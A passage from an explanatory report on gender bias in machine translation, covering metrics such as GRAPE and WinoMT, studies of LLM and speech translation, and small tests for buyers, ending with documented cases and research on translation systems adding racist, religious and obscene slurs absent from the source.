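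The results changed when the researchers directly asked GPT-4o for every possible gender alternative for the 30 basic sentences. It gave an average of 2.4 versions in Greek and 3.8 in German. In German, 29% of the versions were masculine, 29% feminine and 16% neutral. In Greek, 47% were masculine, 50% feminine and almost none neutral. Most of EuroLLM's answers to the same request were unusable, and some of those were in English.

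Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025), in *Assumed Identities*, proposed a way of measuring the lean over many translations. Their dataset, GAMBIT, consists of English texts with occupations of unstated gender. The accompanying measure, GRAPE, compares how often a system uses a gender with how often it should, according to a reference that the tester chooses:

GRAPE = (share of that gender in the translations ÷ share in the reference) − 1

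A score of 0 means the two shares are equal, 1 means the gender appears twice as often as in the reference, and −1 means it never appears. The reference can be an even split or employment figures. The measure makes the tester's choice of reference explicit, but it can't be used to determine which reference is right.

Murillo, Perez-de-Viñaspre and Perez (2026), in *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language*, used GRAPE on translations from Basque, which has no grammatical gender. They translated and corrected an English test set to produce 1,827 Basque sentences about people in 78 occupations. Fifteen systems, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Google Translate, translated these into Spanish. All but one, which had no French version, also translated them into French. The reference was the share of men and women in each job, according to July 2025 figures from the Basque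 public employment service.

All the systems favoured masculine forms, most extremely for housekeepers. Women are 96.5% of housekeepers in the Basque figures, but the masculine score was 23.4 in Spanish and 24.6 in French, meaning that masculine forms appeared about 25 times as often as they would if they matched the workforce. The score can be this high only because so few housekeepers are men. In a job with equal numbers of men and women, a system that used only masculine forms would score 1. By this measure, the systems also used masculine forms far too often for tailors, receptionists, cashiers and hairdressers. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems made feminine more often than the reference, and only slightly (0.18 in Spanish and 0.16 in French).

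The systems tended to use more feminine forms for jobs with more women. The correlation between their feminine forms and the share of women in each job was 0.49 for GPT-5 in Spanish, 0.39 for Google Translate and 0.19 for Claude Sonnet 4. A high correlation doesn't rule out a masculine default, because a system can follow the differences between jobs and still make every job too masculine.

Training on more Basque seems to improve the correlation. A version of Llama 3.1 70B adapted to Basque reached a correlation of 0.41 in Spanish, compared with 0.22 for the original.

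The researchers also translated masculine and feminine versions of the same Spanish and English sentences into Basque and compared the quality. Most differences were small and not statistically significant. In this study, the bias appears mainly when the target language makes the system choose a gender. The Basque sentences follow templates, and several of the models ran with settings that remove random variation, so the exact shares may differ in ordinary use.

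Newer systems have since gone through a similar test for Turkish. The WMT26 programme published by Machine Translate includes a test suite by Yusuf Öztop on occupational gender bias and male default in Turkish-to-English translation. WMT collects translations of each suite from the systems in its main comparison, so one suite can cover many current systems.

Everyday Turkish can be harder to translate than *O bir doktor* because speakers often drop even the neutral pronoun. In *Gender Bias and Contextual Sensitivity in Machine Translation*, Portillo-Palma and Alvarez-Vidal examine how Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and Gemini translate such sentences.

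Sometimes the person of unstated gender is the writer. An English product review that begins "I bought this" does not reveal the reviewer's gender, but the past tense in Russian usually does. A test based on job titles would miss this problem. *GENDER1PERSON* (Popović and Lapshinova-Koltunski, 2025) tests translation into Russian and Serbian with 1,000 Amazon reviews, spread evenly over ten kinds of product. Its score runs from −100, if every reviewer becomes a woman, to 100, if every reviewer becomes a man.

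### Metrics that score one gender higher

Automatic metrics can also favour one gender. GAMBIT+, an extension of GAMBIT by Filandrianos and colleagues, tests quality estimation metrics on pairs of translations that should differ only in the gender of the occupation and the words that agree with it. The source does not state a gender, so a neutral metric should give both versions the same score. GAMBIT+ reports statistically significant differences in the scores, which tended overall to favour masculine forms.

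As with literal idioms, even a slight difference in score matters if a program keeps only the highest-scoring translation. If the masculine version of each sentence scores a tenth of a point higher, the program discards every feminine version. Always choosing the likelier word exaggerates a slight bias in the same way.

*Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) questions the Icelandic part of GAMBIT+. Some of its feminine versions contain invented words, including a feminine term for "writer". In another pair, the two words for a nuclear power plant operator differ only by "(fem.)" after one of them. A metric's lower score for an invented word would be justified. Masculine job titles can also be correct in Icelandic whatever the person's gender. The critique gives examples but does not estimate how many pairs have such faults. It weakens the Icelandic result more than the general one, because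 Icelandic is only one of eleven target languages in the set.

Someone who relies on a metric can check it with sentences from their own field. A native speaker should write both the masculine and feminine versions of each translation, so that an unnatural feminine form doesn't cause the difference in scores.

### Five standards for a right answer

All these figures depend on what a system should do when the source doesn't state a gender. Suppose 60% of accountants in a country are women, and a system translates 100 separate English sentences that each mention an accountant of unstated gender. In Spanish, it writes *el contable* (masculine) 90 times and *la contable* (feminine) 10 times.

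| Standard | What it asks for | Verdict on the 100 translations |
|---|---|---|
| Match the workforce | 40 masculine, 60 feminine | 50 too many masculine |
| Split evenly | 50 masculine, 50 feminine | 40 too many masculine |
| Use the grammatical masculine | 100 masculine | 10 unjustified feminine |
| Use neutral wording | No gendered forms | 100 faults |
| Show both forms | Two versions of each | 100 faults |

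The masculine GRAPE score would be 1.25 with the workforce as the reference and 0.8 with an even split.

**Matching the workforce** is a standard that anyone can check against official figures. Prates and colleagues argued that a translation tool should show no more inequality than society already has. A system that has to guess will also be wrong least often if it follows the majority in each job. But the tester must choose which country's figures to use. Farkas and Németh found more mismatches with US figures than with Hungarian ones, although the US figures covered fewer categories. *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) likewise compared four commercial systems with both Turkish and US employment data.

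The standard can also excuse a system that never mentions a minority. *Gender bias in machine learning* uses UK figures to separate two kinds of masculine translation. Translating "plumber" as masculine reflects a trade that was 98% male in 2023, whereas translating "professor" as masculine reflects a stereotype, since only 56% of university teachers were men. The distinction helps explain why a system favours one gender, but a woman who works as a plumber is still always translated as a man.

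An **even split** avoids both choosing a country and suggesting that a job belongs to one gender. Farkas and Németh note that some researchers favour it, but they reject it because real jobs are rarely balanced. It works better as a standard for a large collection of sentences than as an instruction for translating one. Suppose 90% of the people in a job are women. A system that picks a gender at random will be wrong about half the people, while one that always writes "she" will be wrong about a tenth. Random choices could also change an accountant's gender partway through a report, making one person seem like two.

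Many languages conventionally use the grammatical masculine for a person of unknown gender. Murillo and colleagues accept that this convention explains part of their results, since masculine is the unmarked form in Spanish and French. A test that treats every *el contable* as sexist would fail much ordinary Spanish. However, the convention cannot justify "He is a doctor" as a translation from Turkish, because English has other options. It also does not explain why systems make nurses feminine, since it would make them masculine too. Savoldi and colleagues cite research suggesting that generic masculine words lead readers to think of men, so the conventional form may not be neutral in effect.

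**Neutral wording** comes closest to the source because it adds no gender. "They are a doctor" works in English, and German has *Reinigungskraft*, a word for a cleaner of any gender. Not every job has such a word, and a long paraphrase can sound evasive in a notice or a novel. English "they" can also be misread as plural.

Systems also translate inclusive language less well. *FairTranslate* (2025) compared translations from English into French and found lower scores for inclusive forms than for masculine or feminine ones. For gender-balanced jobs, the gap reached 11% on BLEU and 4% on COMET. BLEU probably overstated the gap because it rewards shared words, but COMET also showed one.

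**Showing both forms** lets the user see that there is a choice, which a single translation cannot do. Someone writing about a particular accountant usually knows which form is right. But the number of versions multiplies with each person of unstated gender. A sentence with three such people has 8 masculine and feminine combinations, or 27 if each person also has a neutral option. Savoldi and colleagues cite a study that found more than ten alternatives for realistic sentences. The displays they describe in Google Translate and DeepL work for simple sentences and offer only masculine and feminine forms. There is no room for a second version in subtitles or in systems that translate without a person present.

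These standards suit different purposes. The translator of a letter to a named client needs to find out the client's gender, while a job advertisement calls for neutral wording or both gendered forms. A general statement in a Spanish contract may use the masculine by convention. Employment figures are most useful for detecting when a system presents an occupation as more male or more female than it is, but they are a poor guide to any one person's gender.

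### No simple fix, but some progress

The review by Savoldi and colleagues, in the June 2025 issue of *Patterns*, covers 133 research papers published up to the end of 2024. It revisits the promise made to Schiebinger in 2014 and concludes that no simple technical solution exists. Fifty-one of the papers proposed a remedy. No remedy was clearly the best, and most dealt with one kind of sentence or a few languages.

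The research also had large gaps. It examined single sentences in 118 papers, although the gender missing from a sentence is often given elsewhere in the document. It treated gender as binary in 105 papers and used human evaluation in only 40. English and German was the most studied pair, with 58 papers, while most other pairs had one or two.

The review mainly argues that researchers do not agree on what an unbiased system would do, or whether one is possible. In one survey it cites, users also disagreed about how to translate newer English pronouns such as "xe". More data or a larger network can't settle these disagreements.

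Prates and colleagues were much more hopeful in 2018, expecting unbiased results with relatively little effort. Later evidence partly supports them. Google Translate and DeepL now show two forms for some sentences where they once gave one. Further training can also help. In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), the masculine share in neutral sentences was about 85% for two basic models and 75% for one trained to follow translation instructions. GPT-4o produced a fairly even mix of genders in German when asked for alternatives.

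Both positions can be right, since one is about solving the problem completely and the other about reducing it. But better models alone have not reliably reduced the masculine default. GPT-4o favoured men more than the older kind of service did when given an ordinary request, and GPT-5 still favoured masculine forms in the Basque test. The clearest improvements came from adding an instruction or showing a second answer on the screen. Stronger models have appeared since these experiments and need new tests.

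### Testing a service with gender-ambiguous sentences

A buyer can run a small version of these tests before choosing a service. It needs someone who reads the target language well.

1. Choose the standard first, and write it down. Otherwise it is tempting to pick the one that makes the results look good.
2. List about twenty occupations from the field in question, including some that mostly women do and some that mostly men do. Write several sentences for each, and make sure that none gives a clue to gender.
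3. Translate the sentences one at a time and then as a single document. A service may show two forms for one sentence and choose silently in a longer text.
4. Count masculine, feminine, neutral and double forms for each occupation. Keep mistranslations separate, or a weak system may appear less biased than it is.
5. Repeat the test with an instruction such as "Do not add a gender that the source does not state", if the service accepts instructions.

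For example, a hospital might find that its service translates 38 of 40 surgeons as masculine and 37 of 40 nurses as feminine. The total would be 41 masculine and 39 feminine, which looks balanced, so the hospital would need to count each job separately to see the stereotype.

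## When the source states a gender and the translation changes it

"The doctor finished her shift" makes it clear that the doctor is a woman, so a Spanish translation beginning *El doctor* (masculine) is wrong. Testers can therefore count these errors and compare how often they occur for women and for men, without first deciding whether translations should match employment figures or split evenly between the genders.

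### Two sentences that differ by one pronoun

The best-known test is WinoMT, which Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer introduced in *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2019). Each of its 3,888 English sentences mentions two people by job or role and has a pronoun that refers to one of them, as in this pair:

- The doctor asked the nurse to help **her** in the operation.
- The doctor asked the nurse to help **him** in the operation.

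The pronoun refers to the doctor both times, so Spanish needs *la doctora* in the first sentence and *el doctor* in the second. The source doesn't state the nurse's gender, and it doesn't affect the score. A system that associates doctors with men may write *El doctor le pidió a la enfermera que le ayudara* in both cases. Spanish *le* can mean "him" or "her", so a reader would have no hint that the doctor was a woman.

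Other mistakes can be noticed from the translation alone. In one WinoMT sentence, a janitor dislikes a baker because "she" always messes up the kitchen. Google Translate made the baker a man, *el panadero*, but kept *ella*, "she", so a Spanish reader would wonder who the woman was.

WinoMT has almost equal numbers of sentences about men and women, plus 240 with a neutral pronoun. It also has equal numbers of cases that match stereotypes based on US employment figures, such as a female nurse, and cases that go against them, such as a male receptionist.

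To mark a translation, one program finds the word that translates "doctor" and another determines its gender from its form and article. In a check of samples from every system and language, native speakers agreed with the programs 87% of the time and with each other 90% of the time. Some mismatches come from features of the languages themselves, such as French *l'*, which is the same before masculine and feminine nouns.

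### Three measures and the first results

**Accuracy** is the share of sentences in which the person has the right gender in the translation.

**The gap between men and women**, written ΔG, is the F1 score for men minus the F1 score for women. F1 combines precision and recall. For women, precision is the share of feminine translations that refer to women, and recall is the share of women whom the system translates as feminine.

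F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a system translates 50 sentences about men and 50 about women. It keeps the correct gender in 45 of the sentences about men and 20 of those about women, and switches it in the rest.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 of 75 = 0.60 | 45 of 50 = 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Women | 20 of 25 = 0.80 | 20 of 50 = 0.40 | 0.53 |

Accuracy is 65% and ΔG is 0.19, or 19 points.

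**The stereotype gap**, ΔS, is the score on stereotyped sentences minus the score on counter-stereotyped ones. Stanovsky and colleagues define it with F1, but their published code uses accuracy, as Kappl (2025) points out in *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?*

In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial services and two research models on eight target languages between them. The table shows a selection.

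| System (2019) | Into | Accuracy | ΔG | ΔS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | Spanish | 53.1% | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Google Translate | French | 63.6% | 6.4 | 26.7 |
| Microsoft Translator | German | 74.1% | 0.0 | 30.2 |
| SYSTRAN | Arabic | 47.0% | 49.4 | 5.3 |

The last two rows show why one measure isn't enough. Microsoft's system did equally well on men and women in German, but was much more accurate when their jobs fitted the stereotype. SYSTRAN had a small stereotype gap in Arabic, but did far worse on women than on men. A system that made everyone masculine would have no stereotype gap, because half the people are men both in the group whose jobs fit the stereotype and in the group whose jobs don't.

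Stanovsky and colleagues also put "pretty" before the women's job titles and "handsome" before the men's. Google Translate's accuracy in Spanish rose from 53.1% to 63.5%, so adding a stereotyped adjective sometimes produced the correct gender when the pronoun alone had not. This isn't a practical fix, because whoever adds the adjective must already know which person the pronoun refers to.

The stereotype gap persisted in later NMT systems. In *The power of Prompts* (2024), the open model NLLB-200 got the gender right in Spanish in 89.3% of stereotyped sentences and 58.1% of counter-stereotyped ones.

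### Did the system use the pronoun?

A system can get a WinoMT answer right by luck. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", a system that translates every librarian as a woman will correctly write *la bibliotecaria* in Italian without using the word "she". *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, a study from March 2026, uses two further measures to separate luck from use of context.

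Minimal pair accuracy gives credit only if the system gets both versions of a sentence right, with *la bibliotecaria* for "she" and *il bibliotecario* for "he". A system that ignores the pronoun can reach 50% on ordinary accuracy but scores 0 on this measure. A system that picks a gender at random for each sentence scores about 25%.

Prior bias measures which gender a system chooses when the pronoun gives no clue. The researchers rewrote WinoMT with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair", and counted the genders in the Italian translations:

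prior bias = masculine translations ÷ (masculine + feminine translations)

The count leaves out translations whose gender the program couldn't identify. The sentences used to measure prior bias have no correct gender, but the bias helps explain errors on the original sentences. If a model makes 85% of people masculine when the sentence gives no clue to their gender, its high score on men is weak evidence that it used the word "he" to choose the gender.

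The study tested three LLMs with the same design and 7 billion parameters each. Llama 2 is a general model. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on monolingual text and translations. TowerInstruct is TowerBase after instruction tuning, which here means training on example instructions for translation tasks, paired with good responses. The table compares these models with three older NMT systems from the researchers' earlier work, for which the study does not report prior bias.

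| Model | Accuracy, all | Men | Women | Both halves of a pair | Prior bias (masculine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% | 80.8% | 23.3% | 13.1% | 85.3% |
| TowerBase | 47.4% | 78.4% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 85.6% |
| TowerInstruct | 58.6% | 72.9% | 52.0% | 36.7% | 75.2% |
| OPUS-MT (NMT) | 42.6% | 70.1% | 20.6% | 6.1% | – |
| NLLB-200 (NMT) | 57.0% | 79.6% | 41.8% | 30.2% | – |
| mBART (NMT) | 60.9% | 83.2% | 46.5% | 38.5% | – |

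(The first column is lower than the average of the next two because it includes the 240 neutral sentences, on which the models scored practically nothing.)

The LLMs did not generally beat the older designs. Even TowerInstruct scored slightly lower than mBART on overall accuracy and on pairs. Further training on translations made no useful difference, although it is known to have improved TowerBase's general translation quality.

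Instruction tuning made a difference. TowerInstruct got the gender right for more than twice as many women as TowerBase and for three times as many pairs, and its masculine default was about ten points weaker. It got fewer men right, so part of the change was a shift towards feminine forms. But switching gender at random would get at most 25% of pairs right, and TowerInstruct exceeded that, so it must have been using the pronoun more often. Its correct pairs were split evenly between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men. In the other two LLMs, about three-quarters of the correct pairs involved jobs associated with women, and neither model produced the Italian feminine for "mechanic".

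The researchers also measured how much attention the models paid to "she" or "her" while producing the job title. In one of the most responsive attention heads, this attention rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of the increase therefore came before the translations improved. TowerBase may have learned to connect the pronoun with the job but made little use of the connection until instruction tuning. Attention figures can't prove this, because they show only correlation.

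All three LLMs are small and old by 2026 standards, and the study covers only English to Italian. However, it includes two examples from ChatGPT, dated 29 September 2025. ChatGPT translated a housekeeper referred to as "he" as *la governante* (feminine), and a farmer referred to as "she" as *il contadino* (masculine). These examples show that a leading service could still make the mistake, but not how often it did.

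Kappl (February 2025) found much better results for an LLM. The test compared GPT-4o-mini with five commercial translation services on 288 German sentences based on WinoMT. GPT-4o-mini was the most accurate in all seven target languages. In Spanish it got 95.8% right, compared with 83.1% for DeepL and 66.8% for Google Translate, which turned *die Managerin*, a female manager, into the masculine *el gerente*. In Russian GPT-4o-mini got only 55.4% right, though the scoring program counted every gender it couldn't identify as an error.

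The two studies are compatible because Kappl tested a different LLM on an easier problem. German *Managerin* is feminine by its form, whereas English "manager" gets its gender from a pronoun that may be several words away. Neither study shows that LLMs as a group are better or worse than NMT at preserving gender.

In more recent tests, translations from English still contain many gender errors. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026), translations of sentences with a gender cue had the correct gendered words 59.2% of the time on average. The figure rose to 65.2% when the instructions repeated the person's gender, a repetition that should have been unnecessary.

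### Errors in ordinary speech transcripts

WinoMT sentences are artificial and deliberately tricky. Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026) looked at more natural English in *ConGA*, a set of guidelines for marking gender in a text and its translation. A linguist labelled references to people in transcribed speech as masculine, feminine or ambiguous, and marked every word in the Italian translation that showed a person's gender. Each label had a number to show which person it referred to.

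The translations came from TowerInstruct 7B and mBART. The table covers the cases where the English made the gender clear and the annotators could match it with a gender in the Italian.

| System | Feminine changed to masculine | Masculine changed to feminine |
|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 8 of 112 (7%) | 0 of 173 (0%) |
| mBART | 25 of 113 (22%) | 2 of 167 (1%) |

Nearly all the errors therefore affected women. One sentence is about women who had to leave work once they married, because their husbands wouldn't let them work. Both systems wrote *sposate*, the feminine for "married", but then used *li*, the masculine "them", for the same women.

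The English did not specify a gender in many other places. When the translation added one, it was masculine in 215 of 250 cases for TowerInstruct and 221 of 250 for mBART.

The 7% error rate is much lower than TowerInstruct's result on WinoMT, where it failed on 48% of women. Natural speech often has clearer clues to gender, such as the word "women". WinoMT also counts an unidentifiable gender as an error, while the table above leaves such cases out. Rescigno and colleagues report that only 35% of feminine references in the English had a correct feminine match in TowerInstruct's Italian. The other 65% were not necessarily wrong, because Italian speakers usually drop subject pronouns, so many English references have no gendered counterpart.

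### When the system can hear the speaker

"I have become a student" doesn't state the speaker's gender in words, but Italian needs *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man. *Gender in Danger?* (2020) explains that traditional speech translation transcribes the recording and then translates the transcript, so the translation stage has no access to the voice. A direct system translates from the recording and can use the voice to choose between the two forms.

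*Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (Conti, Fucci and colleagues, November 2025) examined when translation systems change a gender given in the source. The study used English recordings for which the speakers' gender was on record, and translated them into Spanish, French and Italian. The better of two types of direct system chose the right form for 77% to 81% of feminine terms and 91% to 94% of masculine ones. The other type was right for 39% to 50% of feminine terms and 73% to 77% of masculine ones.

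To see what the voice contributed, the researchers removed the audio from the better system and checked which form the rest of the network favoured. It favoured the masculine by 74% to 81% on average, more than the 68% to 71% masculine share in its training data. The audio often reversed this. For "become" in one recording, the system favoured *diventato* (masculine) by 85% without the audio and *diventata* (feminine) by 99% with it.

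The researchers then masked small parts of the sound to find which ones affected the choice. Masking the most influential parts changed the gender in 37% to 47% of cases. In those cases, the most influential word was most often "I". The system can therefore get gender from a spoken "I", as it can from "he" or "she" in a text. The main clue was the voice's formants, the resonances that distinguish vowels and also vary between speakers. Earlier researchers had assumed it was pitch.

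Masking changed 52% to 67% of the feminine choices but only 19% to 25% of the masculine ones. The systems apparently needed evidence from the voice to produce a feminine form and defaulted to the masculine without it. The study used older systems because their training data is public, and it did not test LLMs that accept speech.

Using the voice makes the translation right more often for the speakers in this test, but a voice doesn't establish anyone's gender. A system that relies on it will misgender people whose voices don't match the patterns it learned, including some transgender speakers, and it cannot recognise a non-binary speaker. Conti and colleagues say they do not recommend the practice, but some evaluations reward it. In *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation* (2026), one prompt tells an LLM judge to determine the speaker's gender from the voice and to give a low score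 if the translation is wrong or ambiguous. A gender-neutral translation would lose points under that rule. Anyone translating an interview or a meeting can avoid the problem by asking the speakers which forms to use.

Speech translation systems also get gender wrong when the words state it. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Speech Translation* (2020) introduced a version of WinoMT read aloud by one American woman, so only the wording indicates the gender of the person described. *Hearing to Translate* (December 2025) reported large gaps between results for men and women on this test among 22 systems. In systems that transcribe first, the gap depended mainly on which LLM translated the transcript. It was substantial with Gemma 3 and much smaller with Tower+, a model specialised in translation. Replacing the speech recogniser is therefore unlikely to fix the problem.

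### Singular "they" and newer pronouns

Some people use "they" for themselves, and others use neopronouns, which are newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ey". In *What about em?* (2023), Lauscher, Nozza and colleagues tested how Google Translate, Bing and DeepL handled these pronouns in 164 English sentences. They tested all three systems on Danish, French, German and Italian, and tested Google Translate and Bing on Persian as well.

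The services copied "xe" and "ey" unchanged in about 58% of cases. Copying can be reasonable, but the results were often nonsense. "Olivia found eir ring" became a German sentence about *einen Eir-Ring*, as if "Eir" were a kind of ring. When the services translated a neopronoun, they used a gendered pronoun 56% of the time. The services did better with "they", keeping it neutral in 65% of the cases where they chose an existing singular pronoun. But only half of the Italian translations of "they" sentences were grammatical. From Danish to English, the services turned the neutral *hen* into "he" about 72% of the time and never into "they".

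These results are old, and the services have changed since. The accompanying survey is still useful because the researchers asked 44 people, whom they sought mainly through LGBTQ+ groups, what a good translation would be. The most popular answer was to use a target-language pronoun for the same identity, but there was no consensus. For "Liam received a good grade, so they were happy", German speakers repeated "Liam", wrote "the person", left out the pronoun or used the neopronoun *dey*. Lauscher and colleagues therefore recommend letting users choose. If that isn't possible, wording that avoids gender is less likely to do harm than a guess.

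LLMs make similar errors even when they are not translating. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that they often replaced neopronouns with "he" or "she", though stronger models did so less often.

*FairTranslate* tested four LLMs in 2025 on 2,418 English–French sentence pairs, made up of 806 sentences about people's jobs, each in a masculine, a feminine and an inclusive version. The inclusive French uses forms such as *iel* for singular "they" and *un.e* for "a". The table shows how many of the 806 inclusive sentences the models translated using any such form. The last column is for prompts that asked for a translation "without gender bias" and listed some inclusive French forms.

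| Model | Plain request | With added instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 86 |

The figures make the models look worse than they were, for two reasons. First, 310 of the 806 English sentences deliberately contain no clue to gender, so a model couldn't infer from them that an inclusive form was required. Second, the added instructions said to use inclusive forms "only if explicitly requested", which may have reduced their use. Even so, 86 is only 17% of the 496 sentences that contain a clue.

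In 246 sentences with singular "they", Gemma 2 usually wrote a plural pronoun such as *ils*, and it still did so in nearly half of them with the added instructions. A few of the sentences could be read as singular or plural, but in most of them "they" was clearly singular, so the error was in interpreting the English rather than in choosing a French form. As a side effect, the instructions made Mistral and Llama 3.3 less likely to use feminine job titles for women.

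### A test with ten sentences

A reader of the target language can run a small minimal-pair test in about half an hour. In these English sentences, "herself" or "himself" can only refer to the person with the job, so the correct gender is unambiguous.

1. The surgeon introduced herself to the patient.
2. The electrician cut herself on a wire.
3. The pilot blamed herself for the delay.
4. The farmer repaired the tractor herself.
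5. The plumber locked herself out of the van.
6. The nurse introduced herself to the patient.
7. The secretary blamed herself for the mistake.
8. The housekeeper cut herself on a broken glass.
9. The teacher prepared the lesson herself.
10. The hairdresser burned herself on the dryer.

A tester can translate each sentence, then change "herself" to "himself" and translate it again in a new request, so that the first answer can't influence the second. Any job that has the same form for men and women in the target language needs to be replaced. The two translations should differ only in the person's gender and any words that agree with it. The table shows some possible results in Spanish.

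| Job | With "herself" | With "himself" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | *La cirujana* | *El cirujano* | Pass |
| Plumber | *El fontanero* | *El fontanero* | The woman has become a man |
| Teacher | *La maestra* | *El profesor* | The gender is right, but the job has changed |

The teacher example is based on a pattern Kappl observed. *Maestra* usually suggests a primary school and *profesor* a secondary school or university, so the woman seems to have a more junior post. It helps to count such changes separately from wrong genders, and to note the service, the model and the date.

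One failure is enough to prove that a service can get a stated gender wrong, but ten pairs are too few to estimate precisely how often it does. A service that fails on one pair in ten would still pass all ten about 35% of the time. Three failures out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so a service with two failures may be no better than one with four. Showing with 95% confidence that a service fails on fewer than 1% of such pairs would take about 300 pairs without a single failure. That result would apply only to sentences as simple as these, not to sentences like "The doctor asks the nurse to help her."

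## Racist, ethnic and religious slurs that were not in the source

Machine translation sometimes turns a harmless message into a slur. Researchers call this added toxicity, meaning insulting or hateful wording in a translation that has no counterpart in the source. It is a critical error because readers who can't read the source will naturally blame the writer for the insult, which could lead them to a harmful belief or act.

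### Incidents on WeChat, Instagram and X

On 11 October 2017, Ann James, a Black American theatre director in Shanghai, told her colleagues in a WeChat group that she was running late. A Chinese colleague's reply referred to her as *hei laowai* (黑老外), a neutral term for a Black foreigner. WeChat's built-in translation read "The [N-word] is late". She doubted that her colleague would use such a word, and a friend confirmed that the Chinese was neutral, according to Sixth Tone's *WeChat Apologizes for Translating ‘Black Foreigner’ as N-Word*.

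That's Shanghai (2017) tried the phrase in the iPhone app and got the slur only sporadically, in messages with a negative word such as "late" or "lazy". In other messages the app translated it as "foreigner" or "black foreigner". Sixth Tone got similar results in its own tests that evening. WeChat apologised and said that it had fixed the problem as soon as users reported it. The Independent reported that the company blamed its translation algorithms, but this did not answer James's question of why the word was in the translator at all.

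In October 2023, an Instagram user set up a profile to check a fault that a Palestinian friend had described. It contained the English word "Palestinian", a Palestinian flag and the Arabic phrase *alhamdulillah*, "praise be to God". When he pressed "See translation", Instagram wrote "Praise be to God, Palestinian terrorists are fighting for their freedom". With the Arabic phrase alone, it wrote "Thank God", as 404 Media reported. After he posted a video of the fault, the translation changed but still contained "Palestinian terrorists". Meta, which owns Instagram, apologised for what it called "inappropriate Arabic translations" and said it had fixed them, according to the BBC's *Instagram sorry for adding 'terrorist' to some Palestinian user bios*. The user said that the fault had lasted at least three hours. (The section on readers who take a translation for original writing covers a related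 case, a 2017 arrest over a mistranslated greeting.)

In a more recent case, the social network X began using Grok, an LLM, to translate posts automatically for users worldwide in April 2026 (PiunikaWeb, 2026). X's head of product said that the translations had improved substantially in the previous two months. By July, users were sharing screenshots of harmless posts to which Grok had added pornographic text, according to *Twitter's "AI" translate feature is deep into hardcore pornography* (Holwerda, 2026), which relays a report by the news site Futurism. The additions it describes were obscene, not racist. Screenshots can't show how often this happens, but they do show that offensive additions still occur in newer systems.

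### How an insult gets into a translation

Translation models learn slurs from their training text. Text from the web contains plenty of them, and some of its translations are more insulting than their sources. To test the effect of such pairs, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, trained small NMT systems with and without sentence pairs whose two sides contained different numbers of insults from word lists. Removing these pairs cut the number of automatically detected insults from 3,697 to 70 in the Kinyarwanda translations and from 2,320 to 247 in the Spanish ones. The experiment used the same lists to filter the training text and to count insults in the translations, so it could not detect insults missing from the lists. Even so, the drop is strong evidence that bad training pairs were a major cause of the insults.

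The surrounding words can then make a slur more likely. In "The [N-word] is late", the system chose the slur before it wrote "late", but the encoder had already processed the whole Chinese message. If the slur often appeared near complaints in the training text, a complaint in the source would raise its probability. This would explain why the system translated the same phrase without a slur in some messages, though WeChat never confirmed it.

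Some words also have both a neutral and an insulting sense, or a close equivalent that is much ruder. The English word "queer" can be a slur or a word people use for themselves. Costa-jussà and colleagues found that their system sometimes translated it into Spanish and Catalan as *marica*, a derogatory word for a gay man that is related in meaning but far more hostile.

When a word is rare or misspelt, the network has few examples to go on and may treat it as a similar-looking word. The researchers included "doff" as a nonsense term. Their larger model often turned it into an insult, possibly because *dof* is South African slang for "stupid". The smaller model did not, so having learned more slang may have made this error more likely. In another case, the system translated "gangly" into Catalan as a word meaning "bastard".

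Finally, the system may add an insult that corresponds to nothing in the source. "I love being chubby" became a French sentence that contained the word for "fat", which accounted for "chubby", and also a vulgar word for the female genitals.

The cause of the Instagram error remains uncertain. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Hiding Its 'Palestinian Terrorists' Translation Problem Inside a Black Box* reported that Meta had not explained the error six days after the apology. Gabriel Nicholas and Aliya Bhatia of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a research and advocacy group, suggested that the system had learned to associate "Palestinian" with "terrorists" from hostile writing about Palestinians on the web, but acknowledged that nobody outside Meta could be certain. The test with the Arabic phrase alone fits their explanation, since "terrorists" appeared only when "Palestinian" was also in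 the text. The mixture of English, Arabic and an emoji may also have been unusual enough to make the system invent text.

### Insults in 164 languages

In 2022, Costa-jussà and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, made the first large measurement of added toxicity. They tested the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's open NMT model.

The source text was HolisticBias, a set of 472,991 English sentences made by filling in templates. A typical template is "I am a [group] [person]", which gives sentences like "I am a disabled parent". The set has nearly 600 terms for groups in 13 categories, including race and ethnicity, religion, nationality and disability, and combines them with 30 nouns such as "parent" and "kid". Some templates are neutral, while others express love or hatred, as in "I hate [group]".

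A program searched each translation for words from a list for that language. The lists covered profanity, common insults, hate speech and sexual terms. The program labeled a sentence toxic if it contained at least one listed word as a whole word. It found no listed words in the English sentences, so the researchers counted any it found in the translations as added.

The rate averaged 0.36% across 164 languages and was below 1% in 151 of them. It was above 2% in Luo, Tswana, Yoruba, Southwestern Dinka, Indonesian and Tok Pisin. The highest rate was about 5%, but only because the researchers had dropped languages above that level, whose lists they considered faulty. The results also do not cover several of Asia's largest languages, because the researchers left out Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Thai, where the program could not separate words reliably, and Japanese and Korean for other technical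 reasons.

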